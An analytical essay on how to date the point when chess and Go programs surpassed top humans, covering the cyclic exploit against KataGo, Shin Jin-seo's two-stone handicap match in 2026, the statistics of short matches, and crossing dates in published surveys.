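A program's Elo lead over its normal opponents can shrink as more of them learn an exploit, even if the program stays the same. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against people who do not know the exploit and 10% against people who do. If one opponent in a hundred knows it, the program wins 98% of its games and appears to lead by 686 Elo. If half of them know it, the program wins about 55% and appears to lead by 31 Elo.

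Average strength is still the more useful meaning of "superhuman" for most purposes, including the claims people made about AlphaGo in 2016 and 2017. But average strength depends on who the opponents are and what they know. In 2022, KataGo was superhuman against people who had not learned the cyclic attack. Calling it superhuman without that qualification suggests that it would also have beaten people who had learned the attack.

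### Did AlphaGo have the same weakness?

Nobody has shown whether AlphaGo evaluated rings of stones incorrectly. Tseng and colleagues list KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and Fine Art as programs that the cyclic attack has beaten. AlphaGo's absence from the list is not evidence that it was safe, because DeepMind never released the program and outside researchers therefore cannot train an attacker against it.

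In the closest test, Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind trained an attacker against a faithful copy of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90% of games when the copy did not search and 65% when it had 800 visits. Their estimates of the copy's strength at 800 visits range from the world's top 300 to slightly above the best humans. Gleave and colleagues describe the exploit as distinct from the ones that beat KataGo, so the result shows that a close relative of AlphaGo was exploitable, but not that it misjudged rings.

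The version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol had learned partly from human games, unlike KataGo. This probably gave it little protection, because large rings are very rare in human games too. It shared enough with the programs on the list, including convolutional networks and practice against itself, that it may well have had the same weakness. No sign of it appeared in Lee's five games or the 60 online games against AlphaGo Master, but that does not settle the question, because three years of public play against KataGo did not reveal it either.

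## Shin Jin-seo against KataGo with two handicap stones, 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. Few people thought a human could still beat a top program on even terms, so Shin began each game with two handicap stones. He lost the first game and won the next two.

| Game | Date in July | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | KataGo | Shin resigned |
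| 2 | 19 | Shin | 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 | Shin | 11.5 points |

### The conditions

Shin played Black, and KataGo received only half a point of komi instead of the usual 7.5 or so. In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse, who estimated Shin's head start at 18 to 18.5 points. Other estimates range from about 17 to 19.

Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move on four home-computer graphics cards (Nvidia RTX 3090s) and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (Yangcheng Evening News, 羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin could resign only if he was more than 30 points behind on the board or had lost a large group.

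*Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (Efimenko, 2026) describes the stones and the extra time as an attempt to give both sides roughly equal chances. Few people in the Go world thought they were enough. Guancha (观察者网) cites South Korean press reports that KataGo had overwhelmed other professionals at two stones, and that a single win for Shin would have counted as a success (*受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). In practice against AI, Shin had never won with two stones, only with three.

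### How Shin changed his approach

In game 1, KataGo approached one of Shin's corners from an unusual distance on its second move. Shin said afterwards that the move had ruined his preparation and that he had felt like asking for a restart. He had hoped to reach the middle game about 13 points ahead, which he thought would be enough to survive until the endgame. Instead he played timidly while his lead shrank. After a small mistake on move 90, he had to try to kill a white group in the centre. He failed, and then lost a large group of his own.

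In game 2 Shin chose the "flying knife", a famous corner sequence that can last 50 moves. It used up much of the board while he still had his lead, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. The sequence is so complicated that professionals still make mistakes in it, but Shin had memorised the right answers by studying with KataGo. Morse pointed out that KataGo has no way to allow for an opponent who knows a sequence by heart.

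Shin could not avoid every fight. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the Yangcheng Evening News report on game 2, says that KataGo attacked fiercely in the middle game and that Shin thought for a while he was losing. He survived the fight and kept 4.5 points of his lead by playing the endgame accurately. Game 3 had no big fight. From move 80 Shin built up a large area between the top and the centre and turned it into territory. He then played safe endgame moves, repeatedly checking the count.

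Shin is known for playing like a program. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* says that 37.5% of his moves match the AI's recommendation, compared with 28.5% for the average professional. It quotes him as saying that copying AI moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses. He also said that AI's weakness was being "too perfect", because it would not gamble when behind.

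If Shin had been equally likely to win each of the three games, his one loss would still have come first a third of the time. The order of the results is therefore weak evidence that he adapted. His account of what he changed is better evidence, and the games support it.

Shin never gained ground on KataGo. He lost about 14 points of his head start in game 2 and 7 in game 3, and won because he had started more than 17 points ahead. The same careful play would probably have slowly lost an even game. It was mild anti-computer play, since he played safe partly because KataGo was unlikely to play risky moves to catch up. But it was not an exploit like the cyclic attack, which Morse said played no part in the match.

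### What a handicap match measures

Games without a handicap had stopped being informative years earlier. In January 2019, Aju News reported that the South Korean program HanDol had beaten five leading professionals, ending with Shin. A program would sweep almost any match of practical length whether the best human would win one such game in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

The information one game gives about a rating gap is proportional to s(1 - s), where s is the expected score. This is 0.25 when the sides are equal and about 0.001 when one of them wins one game in 1,000. For players that far apart, one game with a handicap that makes the sides equal therefore gives as much information as about 250 games without a handicap. The organisers can look for the handicap that brings the score close to one half, and that handicap also measures the gap.

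Shin's 2-1 score corresponds to a 120 Elo advantage over KataGo with two stones, but three games are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95% interval for his chance of winning such a game is 0.09 to 0.99, or -393 to +829 Elo. With a uniform prior, the probability that he was the favourite is 0.69. If the handicap had made the two sides exactly equal, he would still have had a 50% chance of winning the match.

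### Why stones do not convert neatly into Elo

A two-stone handicap is worth only about one and a half stones, because the first stone just gives Black the first move without the usual komi, an advantage of about half a stone.

A bigger difficulty is that the same lead is worth more Elo between stronger players, because they make fewer mistakes that could reverse it. Guancha reports that Shin's winning chance at the start of game 3 was 99%. If this figure came from a Go program, as such figures normally do, a lead of 18.5 points is worth about 800 Elo between two copies of that program. It is worth far less between two beginners, who can lose 18.5 points in a single mistake.

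For Shin and KataGo, the answer depends on how much the final margin varies from game to game. The table shows what would happen without the handicap, assuming that KataGo outplays Shin by an average of 18.5 points, which the handicap offsets, and that the margins are normally distributed.

| Standard deviation of the margin | Shin's chance in an even game | KataGo's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 11% | 365 Elo |
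| 10 points | 3% | 591 Elo |
| 5 points | 0.01% | 1,587 Elo |

The 99% figure corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 points. Games involving a human probably vary more, although Shin deliberately played in a way that reduced the variation. There are too few games to know which row is closest.

The 2-1 score does not determine the gap in points precisely either. With a standard deviation of 10, the 95% interval for KataGo's advantage over Shin runs from -5 to +32 points a game, so the score alone does not rule out that Shin is the stronger player without a handicap. All the other evidence suggests that KataGo is stronger, and Shin said that beating AI on even terms was impossible at present.

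The winning margins are a doubtful guide to the gap in strength. Live in the Future subtracts them from the head start and gets a gap of at least 18 points in game 1, 13.5 in game 2 and about 7 in game 3. It suggests that the gap depends on Shin's style, but concedes that three games are far too few to tell. Seven points is about normal komi, so Morse noted that game 3 seemed to imply Shin could have kept it close with a much smaller handicap, an idea he rejected as absurd.

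He was probably right. A player who is ahead gives up points to simplify the position, which makes the gap look larger than it is. But only a player with a big lead can safely avoid fights, and in an even game KataGo would have had more chances to outplay Shin in them. These two effects work in opposite directions, and three games are too few to tell which is larger.

### Earlier handicap games

Before AlphaGo, programs that beat 9-dan professionals had received four or five handicap stones, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. If the best human now needs about two stones from a program, programs have gained six or seven stones on top humans in little more than a decade.

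The most useful comparison is with FineArt, a strong Chinese program that gives professionals two stones in casual online games at a minute a move. Morse estimated that it wins about 90% of these games, and slightly fewer against the best players. If Shin's chance of winning each game against KataGo had been 10%, his chance of winning at least two of the three would have been less than 3%.

Other results also point to a gap of more than two stones. In *Code Name*, a Go forum thread, xela (2026) tallied the results of an April 2026 event where professionals played fast games against an AI program. The professionals lost the only three-stone game on time, won the only four-stone game, won one of three five-stone games, and won both six-stone games. xela had expected a handicap of three or four stones to be about right, based on 2024 games between KataGo and a player called Nakane.

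All of these players had much less time than Shin, and most were probably much weaker. The more his five hours of thinking time helped him, the less the earlier games should lower the estimate of his chances. The next table shows how the 2-1 result changes three prior estimates of his chance of winning a two-stone game, each with a standard deviation of 200 Elo.

| Shin's chance, before the match | Most likely value afterwards | Probability that he was the favourite |
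|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the FineArt games | 31% | 17% |
| 25%, allowing for his strength and extra time | 45% | 39% |
| 50%, as the organisers intended | 58% | 66% |

The middle row seems the most reasonable, because Shin was clearly better placed than the average FineArt opponent but had never won with two stones in practice. It implies that he was still a slight underdog at two stones, even though he won the match.

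### The headlines

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* did not mention the handicap in its headline, and the full headline gave the match length as three hours, though game 2 alone took nearly five hours. The headline of Kang (강, 2026), *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*, reported a comeback win over KataGo and also omitted the handicap, which was mentioned in the photo caption. Guancha's headline began with the handicap.

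The omission changes the meaning of the result. Shin's win with a head start of about 18 points shows that KataGo's advantage may be no larger than that, whereas the same score in an even match would have suggested that a human had caught up. Shin described the result more cautiously than the headlines did, saying that he had not beaten AI but was confident that he had narrowed the gap (Kim [김], 2026, *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*).

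### Why the gap looked smaller than expected

Even people who knew about the handicap were surprised. In online discussions, several had assumed that KataGo was too far ahead of every human for two stones to make much difference.

Some of them pointed out that Shin is exceptional, with a rating about 120 points above the next-best player's. This can explain only part of the result. If the second-best player would win 10% of two-stone games against KataGo, a player rated 120 points higher would win 18%.

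More time would probably have helped KataGo only a little, though others blamed the 20-second limit. Commenters estimated that it could still examine more than 100,000 positions per move on that hardware, and Wang and colleagues had already placed it over 600 rating points above the top human when it examined only 512 positions per move.

A more convincing explanation is that KataGo was not playing in a way suited to a handicap game. It learned mostly from balanced games against itself, so it tends to avoid moves that lose a fraction of a point against the best reply, even if a human would be unlikely to find that reply. It does have a handicap mode, which the developers trained by having copies with more search play copies with less. This taught the stronger side to try aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would struggle to answer. Morse believed the organisers had partly turned this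 mode down, although KataGo's strange second move in game 1 had looked to him like a sign that the mode was on.

In chess, grandmasters who started a knight ahead could beat the best ordinary programs, but they began losing to a network trained specifically to play at such odds. If similar training works in Go, a program could give Shin a larger handicap than the match suggests.

The surprise may also have come from confusing how often KataGo wins with how far ahead it finishes. A program can win practically every even game and still be only a couple of stones stronger than its opponent. Morse thought that KataGo was within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. If so, even a perfect player might struggle to give Shin three stones without setting traps for him. Go players made similar guesses long before AlphaGo. One forum member recalled the great player Go Seigen saying that against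 God he would be unsure of the result with two stones and quite sure of winning with three.

The sponsors want to hold a match every year and gradually make it harder. Morse expected that in 2027 KataGo, still giving two stones, might be allowed to calculate on Shin's time and use its full handicap mode. Each change of settings would make KataGo a different opponent, so the measurement would have to start again. Even if nothing changed, measuring Shin's chance of winning to within ten percentage points would take about 96 games, or 32 years at three games a year.

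## How the crossing date depends on the test chosen

By the time Shin Jin-seo played with two handicap stones, few people doubted that Go programs had passed the best humans, but the date when they did so depends on what counts as passing. The table applies five tests to the main matches in chess and Go.

| Test | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| First win over a champion in a single game | February 1996 (Deep Blue) | March 2016 (AlphaGo) |
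| First match win over a champion | May 1997 (Deep Blue) | March 2016 (AlphaGo) |
| First result whose 95% interval excludes equality | June 2005 (Hydra and Adams) | About New Year 2017 (AlphaGo Master online) |
| Last human win on even terms | 21 November 2005 | 13 March 2016, against AlphaGo |
| No known cheap exploit | Perhaps December 2006 | Not by May 2024 |

The chess dates spread over almost eleven years. Counting fast games would add two more years, because the program Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a rapid tournament in 1994. In Go, the dates for the first four tests fall within ten months of each other, but the fifth test has no date. A stricter definition of a champion would also move the Go dates, because Lee Sedol was not the top-ranked player in 2016. Ke Jie was, and AlphaGo did not win a match against him until May 2017.

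The third test is strict enough that AlphaGo's 5-0 win over Fan Hui fails it. An equal player would win all five games one time in 32, or 3.1%, and a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% on each side. The 5-0 score would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, but adding the five informal games makes the score 8-2, which fails that test too.

Chess has an earlier candidate for this test, the programs' 8.5-3.5 win in Bilbao in October 2004. The rough interval for that result lies just above zero. But only seven of the twelve games were decisive, and programs no stronger than their opponents would win at least six of those seven one time in 16. Hydra's win over Adams, the world number seven, is safer evidence because it excludes equality whatever the draw rate. None of the matches against a world champion or top-ranked player, from Deep Blue in 1997 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, excluded equality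 with that player, so the evidence that machines were stronger came from games against other opponents.

Nobody can apply the fourth test until years afterwards, and it depends on people continuing to play. Human wins in chess stopped in 2005 partly because serious matches stopped a year later. A single game can also decide the date. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* describes a game in which Rustam Kasimdzhanov reached a closed position against Fritz. Grandmaster Lev Alburt, who was watching, thought the position would give an 80% chance of winning against another top grandmaster. Kasimdzhanov opened the position too early, fell below three minutes on his clock and offered to repeat moves. The table doesn't record near misses like this, but a win after November 2005 would have replaced the date.

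In Go, the crossing date also depends on whether to count wins that use an exploit. If they count, the last human win came no earlier than December 2023, because Kellin Pelrine beat a version of KataGo from that month.

New evidence can overturn a crossing date set by the fifth test. Between 2017 and 2022 nobody knew of an easy way to beat the top Go programs, so they would have passed. They failed once researchers found the cyclic attack. The chess date is the weakest entry in the table. It marks the match in which Kramnik's slow plans, which had won him two games in 2002, won him none. That search for weaknesses, with six games and six weeks of practice, was very small compared with the million or so games used to develop the attack on KataGo.

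### Declaring a crossing too early

Most people use the second test, the first match win. If a program plays the champion regularly while it improves, this test tends to date the crossing too early.

Suppose a program gains 50 Elo a year while the champion's strength stays the same. They play five games each year, with no draws. The program is 200 points weaker at the first match, so it will equal the champion four years later.

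| Program's rating relative to the champion | Expected score per game | Chance of winning the match | Chance of at least one match win so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| -200 | 0.24 | 9% | 9% |
| -150 | 0.30 | 16% | 24% |
| -100 | 0.36 | 25% | 43% |
| -50 | 0.43 | 37% | 64% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 82% |

The chance of losing all of the first four matches is 0.906 × 0.841 × 0.749 × 0.632, or 36%. The program therefore has about a 64% chance of winning at least one match before it is the champion's equal. Any such win would probably be reported as the moment machines overtook humans. On average, the first win comes a little over a year too early.

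Requiring an interval that excludes equality tends to date the crossing too late rather than too early. Five games are too few to provide such an interval, so suppose the yearly match has 20 games and the program must win at least 15. It has less than a 1% chance of passing before it is the champion's equal, but only an 8% chance in the match where it is 50 points stronger and 22% in the next one. It probably won't pass until the match where it leads by 150 points, three years after the true crossing.

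### Why matches come late

Real champions do not play a match every year. If the example is changed to one five-game match every four years, the machine is rated 200 points below the champion at the first match, equal at the second and 200 points above at the third. The chance that it wins a match before it equals the champion then falls to 9%. Its first win has a 45% chance of coming when the two are equal and a 45% chance of coming at least four years later.

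Matches are rare partly because they are expensive. Kasparov's 2003 match against Deep Junior had a prize fund of $1 million, and Kramnik received 500,000 euros for playing six games in Bonn. The champion also has to agree. After leaving IBM, Feng-hsiung Hsu offered Kasparov a match, but Kasparov never played it. Kramnik's match in Bahrain came more than five years after Deep Blue's win. A program gaining 50 Elo a year would improve by about 270 points in that time, so it could go from clear underdog to clear favourite between two matches.

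Sponsors also choose when to play. A company that can test its program privately has good reason to wait until it expects to win, which makes the public match later than the crossing. DeepMind's ratings allow a rough estimate of this delay for AlphaGo. If the program improved steadily from 3,144 in October 2015 to 3,739 in March 2016, it passed Lee's level of about 3,600 around the beginning of February, a month before the match. IBM did the opposite in 1996 and lost with a machine its team had assembled only two weeks earlier.

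Once people believe the question is settled, they stop paying for matches. After Kramnik's 4-2 loss in 2006, the computer scientist Monty Newborn said "the science is done." The interval for that match ran from -108 to +383 Elo. Newborn was probably right about who was stronger, given everything else known by then, but the result meant that no match against a world champion would ever provide the missing statistical evidence.

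### Stopping after a win

Deep Blue and its predecessors played three matches against Kasparov, losing in 1989 and 1996 and winning in 1997. They never played him again. If a sponsor stops after a win, the record is biased even if every game was fair.

Suppose a machine and a champion are exactly equal. They play five-game matches without draws until the machine wins one, and then the sponsor retires the machine. The machine always wins the last match, by an average score of 3.44 to 1.56. Someone who knew only about that match would, on average, estimate the machine's lead at about 137 Elo when the true figure is zero.

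Counting all the matches reduces the bias but does not remove it. Half of such machines win their first match, so their records contain no lost matches. The others have longer records with more losses, but each still counts as only one machine in the average. Averaged across machines, the share of points over the whole record is 57%, which corresponds to a lead of about 51 Elo. At 50 Elo a year, this bias alone would put the crossing date a year too early.

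Someone who updates a prior with every result doesn't need to correct for the stopping rule, because given the two players' strengths, the probability of the games played is the same whatever made the sponsor stop. But getting every result is difficult. Defeats in private testing rarely become public, and DeepMind left AlphaGo's two losses to Fan Hui out of the games it published.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey of how fast software improves, recommends relying on assessments that people planned before they knew how well the programs would do. The Arimaa Challenge met this standard better than most, with published rules and a match every year. But it too ended when a program won, so nobody learned whether the human defenders would have regained the title in 2016.

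### Turning Elo into years

Dividing an interval in rating points by the rate at which programs improve gives an interval in time. Grace reports that the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose a fairly steady 50 Elo a year between 1985 and 2007. The association rates commercial programs on thousands of games between them, played on standard hardware.

Deep Blue's 1997 score put its lead over Kasparov between -140 and +310 Elo, a range of 450 points. At 50 points a year, that range equals nine years of machine progress. At the lower limit, machines would have caught up with Kasparov almost three years later, in early 2000. At the upper limit, they would have passed him about six years earlier, in 1991.

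Other evidence makes the early end of this range hard to believe. Deep Thought was still about 300 points below Kasparov in 1990, so its successor would have had to gain all of that within a year. If we take both estimates at face value, the machines went from 300 points below Kasparov in 1990 to 58 above him in 1997, a gain of about 51 points a year. The agreement with Grace's figure is encouraging but partly luck, since the limits of the 1997 interval would give anything from about 23 to 87 points a year.

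The relevant rate is how fast programs gained on humans, which may have been slower than their progress against each other. In his October 2003 ChessBase article *Man vs Machine – who is winning?*, the statistician Jeff Sonas estimated that top grandmasters had been roughly 300 points stronger than computers a decade earlier. By 2003 the two sides were drawing their matches, so computers had gained about 30 points a year. At that rate, Deep Blue's nine years would become fifteen.

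Sonas thought the gap had stopped closing. He collected every game he could find, except blitz games, between a program on the best available hardware and a human rated 2700 or more, and counted seven drawn matches in a row. He concluded that there was "absolutely no evidence" that computers had passed the top grandmasters, that humans seemed to be improving just as fast, and that computers might never pass them. If he had been right about the rates, the conversion would have been meaningless, because the ratings of two players who improve equally fast never cross.

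His data could not support such a firm forecast. The 18 games of the three drawn matches from 2002 and 2003 were consistent with either side being more than 100 points stronger, and a series of drawn matches over a year or two cannot show a trend of 30 to 50 points a year. Less than two years later, Hydra beat Adams 5.5-0.5.

AlphaGo's interval is much wider in rating points but covers much less time. Its 4-1 win over Lee put its lead between -161 and +918 Elo, a range of 1,079 points. The ratings Silver and colleagues published for October 2015 and March 2016 differ by 595 points, or 119 a month, and at that rate the interval covers about nine months. If AlphaGo was 161 points weaker than Lee, it would have caught up with him by late April 2016. The upper limit implies it had passed him in the summer of 2015, which is implausible for a program that lost two games to Fan Hui that October.

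The nine-month figure depends heavily on the 595-point gain, which self-play may have inflated. If half of that gain carried over to games against humans, the interval covers 18 months. Grace estimated in 2013 that Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year over the previous three decades. Anyone who expected that pace to continue would have read the same score as covering several years.

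That slow trend happened to give a good forecast. Crazy Stone beat a professional with four stones in 2013, so at one stone a year programs would have reached even terms with professionals around 2017. But the trend compares very different machines. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui less than a year later. Some of the apparent jump in 2015 therefore came from a company's decision to spend more on hardware.

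### Dates in published work

The research group AI Impacts has published two different crossing dates for chess. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 2006 and notes that Deep Blue's 1997 match win over Kasparov does not imply that it had a higher rating than he did. But *Historic trends in chess AI* describes the same match as the point when chess programs became superhuman.

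AI Impacts uses crossing dates to measure how long machines take to go from beginner level to better than any human. Counting from 1957, when a program played at about beginner level, this took 40 years by the earlier date and 49 by the later one.

The 2006 date comes from the Swedish list, which that year rated the program Rybka 1.2 at 2902, above the highest human rating, Kasparov's 2851. The list is based on thousands of games and includes error bars, so using it avoids the problem of short matches. The weakness, as with DeepMind's ratings for AlphaGo, is uncertainty about how the list's ratings correspond to human ratings. An error of 50 points would move the date by a year.

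In *Computers vs computers and humans* (August 2003), Sonas rated programs only on verified games against humans and put Brutus, the second best, at about 2730 to 2740. Versions of Fritz and Shredder held the top seven places on the Swedish list that July, and the leader had just passed 2800. If Brutus was second to Junior, as Sonas thought, then Fritz and Shredder were at least 60 points weaker against humans than their list ratings implied. Sonas questioned the list's high ratings directly in the third part of his series. Correcting for 60 points would delay the 2006 crossing date by more than a year.

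Faster hardware could make the crossing date earlier. The association tested its programs on an ordinary 1200 MHz processor until 2008, and when it moved to faster machines the average program gained 120 points, equal to 2.4 years of progress at the usual rate. The best available machine should therefore have passed humans earlier than a program on a cheap computer did, and Hydra's result in 2005 fits that.

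Other published figures are not much of a check, because they use the same list. The forum post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts Shredder 9 past human level by 2005. Our World in Data (2024) plots the top program's rating for each year from 1985, using names and ratings that its staff had to copy from a video for the years up to 2019. The agreement between these figures shows that people read the list in the same way, but it is little evidence that the list is right about humans.

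*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the crossing to 2017. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie that May, and Grace notes that a version DeepMind announced in October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version should win more than half. This argument handles a short match unusually well because it doesn't treat the May win as proof that AlphaGo was stronger than Ke.

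Ke lost 3-0 to the May version, so the lower limit of the interval for its strength is 154 points below his, which corresponds to winning 29% of games. The October version beat the May version 89-11, and the lower limit for that gap is 254 points. Even if both lower limits are correct, the October version is 100 points stronger than Ke.

However, the argument assumes that a lead over another program carries over to humans. Grace's conclusion would hold if a little under half of the estimated 363-point gap between the versions carried over to games against Ke, which is plausible for ordinary play. The cyclic attack later showed that such inferences can fail badly in Go, since the attacker beat KataGo but lost to novices. Grace wrote two years before that discovery, and neither her page nor the two on chess covers exploits.

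Textbooks tend to date the crossing to the first famous match. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaGo's 2016 results with showing that self-play can reach world champion level. This is a weaker claim than Grace's, because a program can play at champion level without being stronger than the champion, so a 4-1 win supports it better.

### The wording of expert surveys

AI researchers are surveyed about when machines will reach certain milestones, so someone eventually has to decide whether each milestone has been met. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), a survey of 352 researchers, describes its milestones as matching or surpassing human experts or professionals. Its chart gives a range of years for each one, which reflects the respondents' uncertainty about the future but not possible errors in judging whether a machine has succeeded.

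*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the full wording from a later survey. One milestone is to beat the best StarCraft II players at least 50% of the time, using only video of the screen. This is the most precise of the game questions because it specifies an expected score, but it doesn't specify the number of games. A program that would win half its games in the long run has a 50% chance of winning a five-game match, and one that would win only 43% still has a 37% chance.

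Another milestone is playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. A single tournament depends so much on the cards that a mediocre program could win one and an excellent program could go years without winning.

The Go milestone uses a different test, which requires a program to defeat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played. In their question, Grace and colleagues estimate that Lee Sedol had played 50,000 games in his life and that AlphaGo had played a hundred million against itself, about 2,000 times as many. AlphaGo's win in Seoul therefore does not meet the milestone, however strong the program was.

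The survey calls a task feasible when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to, which also makes the dates of all these milestones earlier than those in the table. A match can show that a lab has succeeded, but the milestone may have become feasible up to a year before, or much earlier if no lab was interested. The game questions also don't specify whether the program must stay frozen or whether its opponents may practise against it. Two people who agree on every StarCraft result could therefore disagree about whether a program has met the milestone if it wins its first ten games but then loses to anyone who has studied it for a month.
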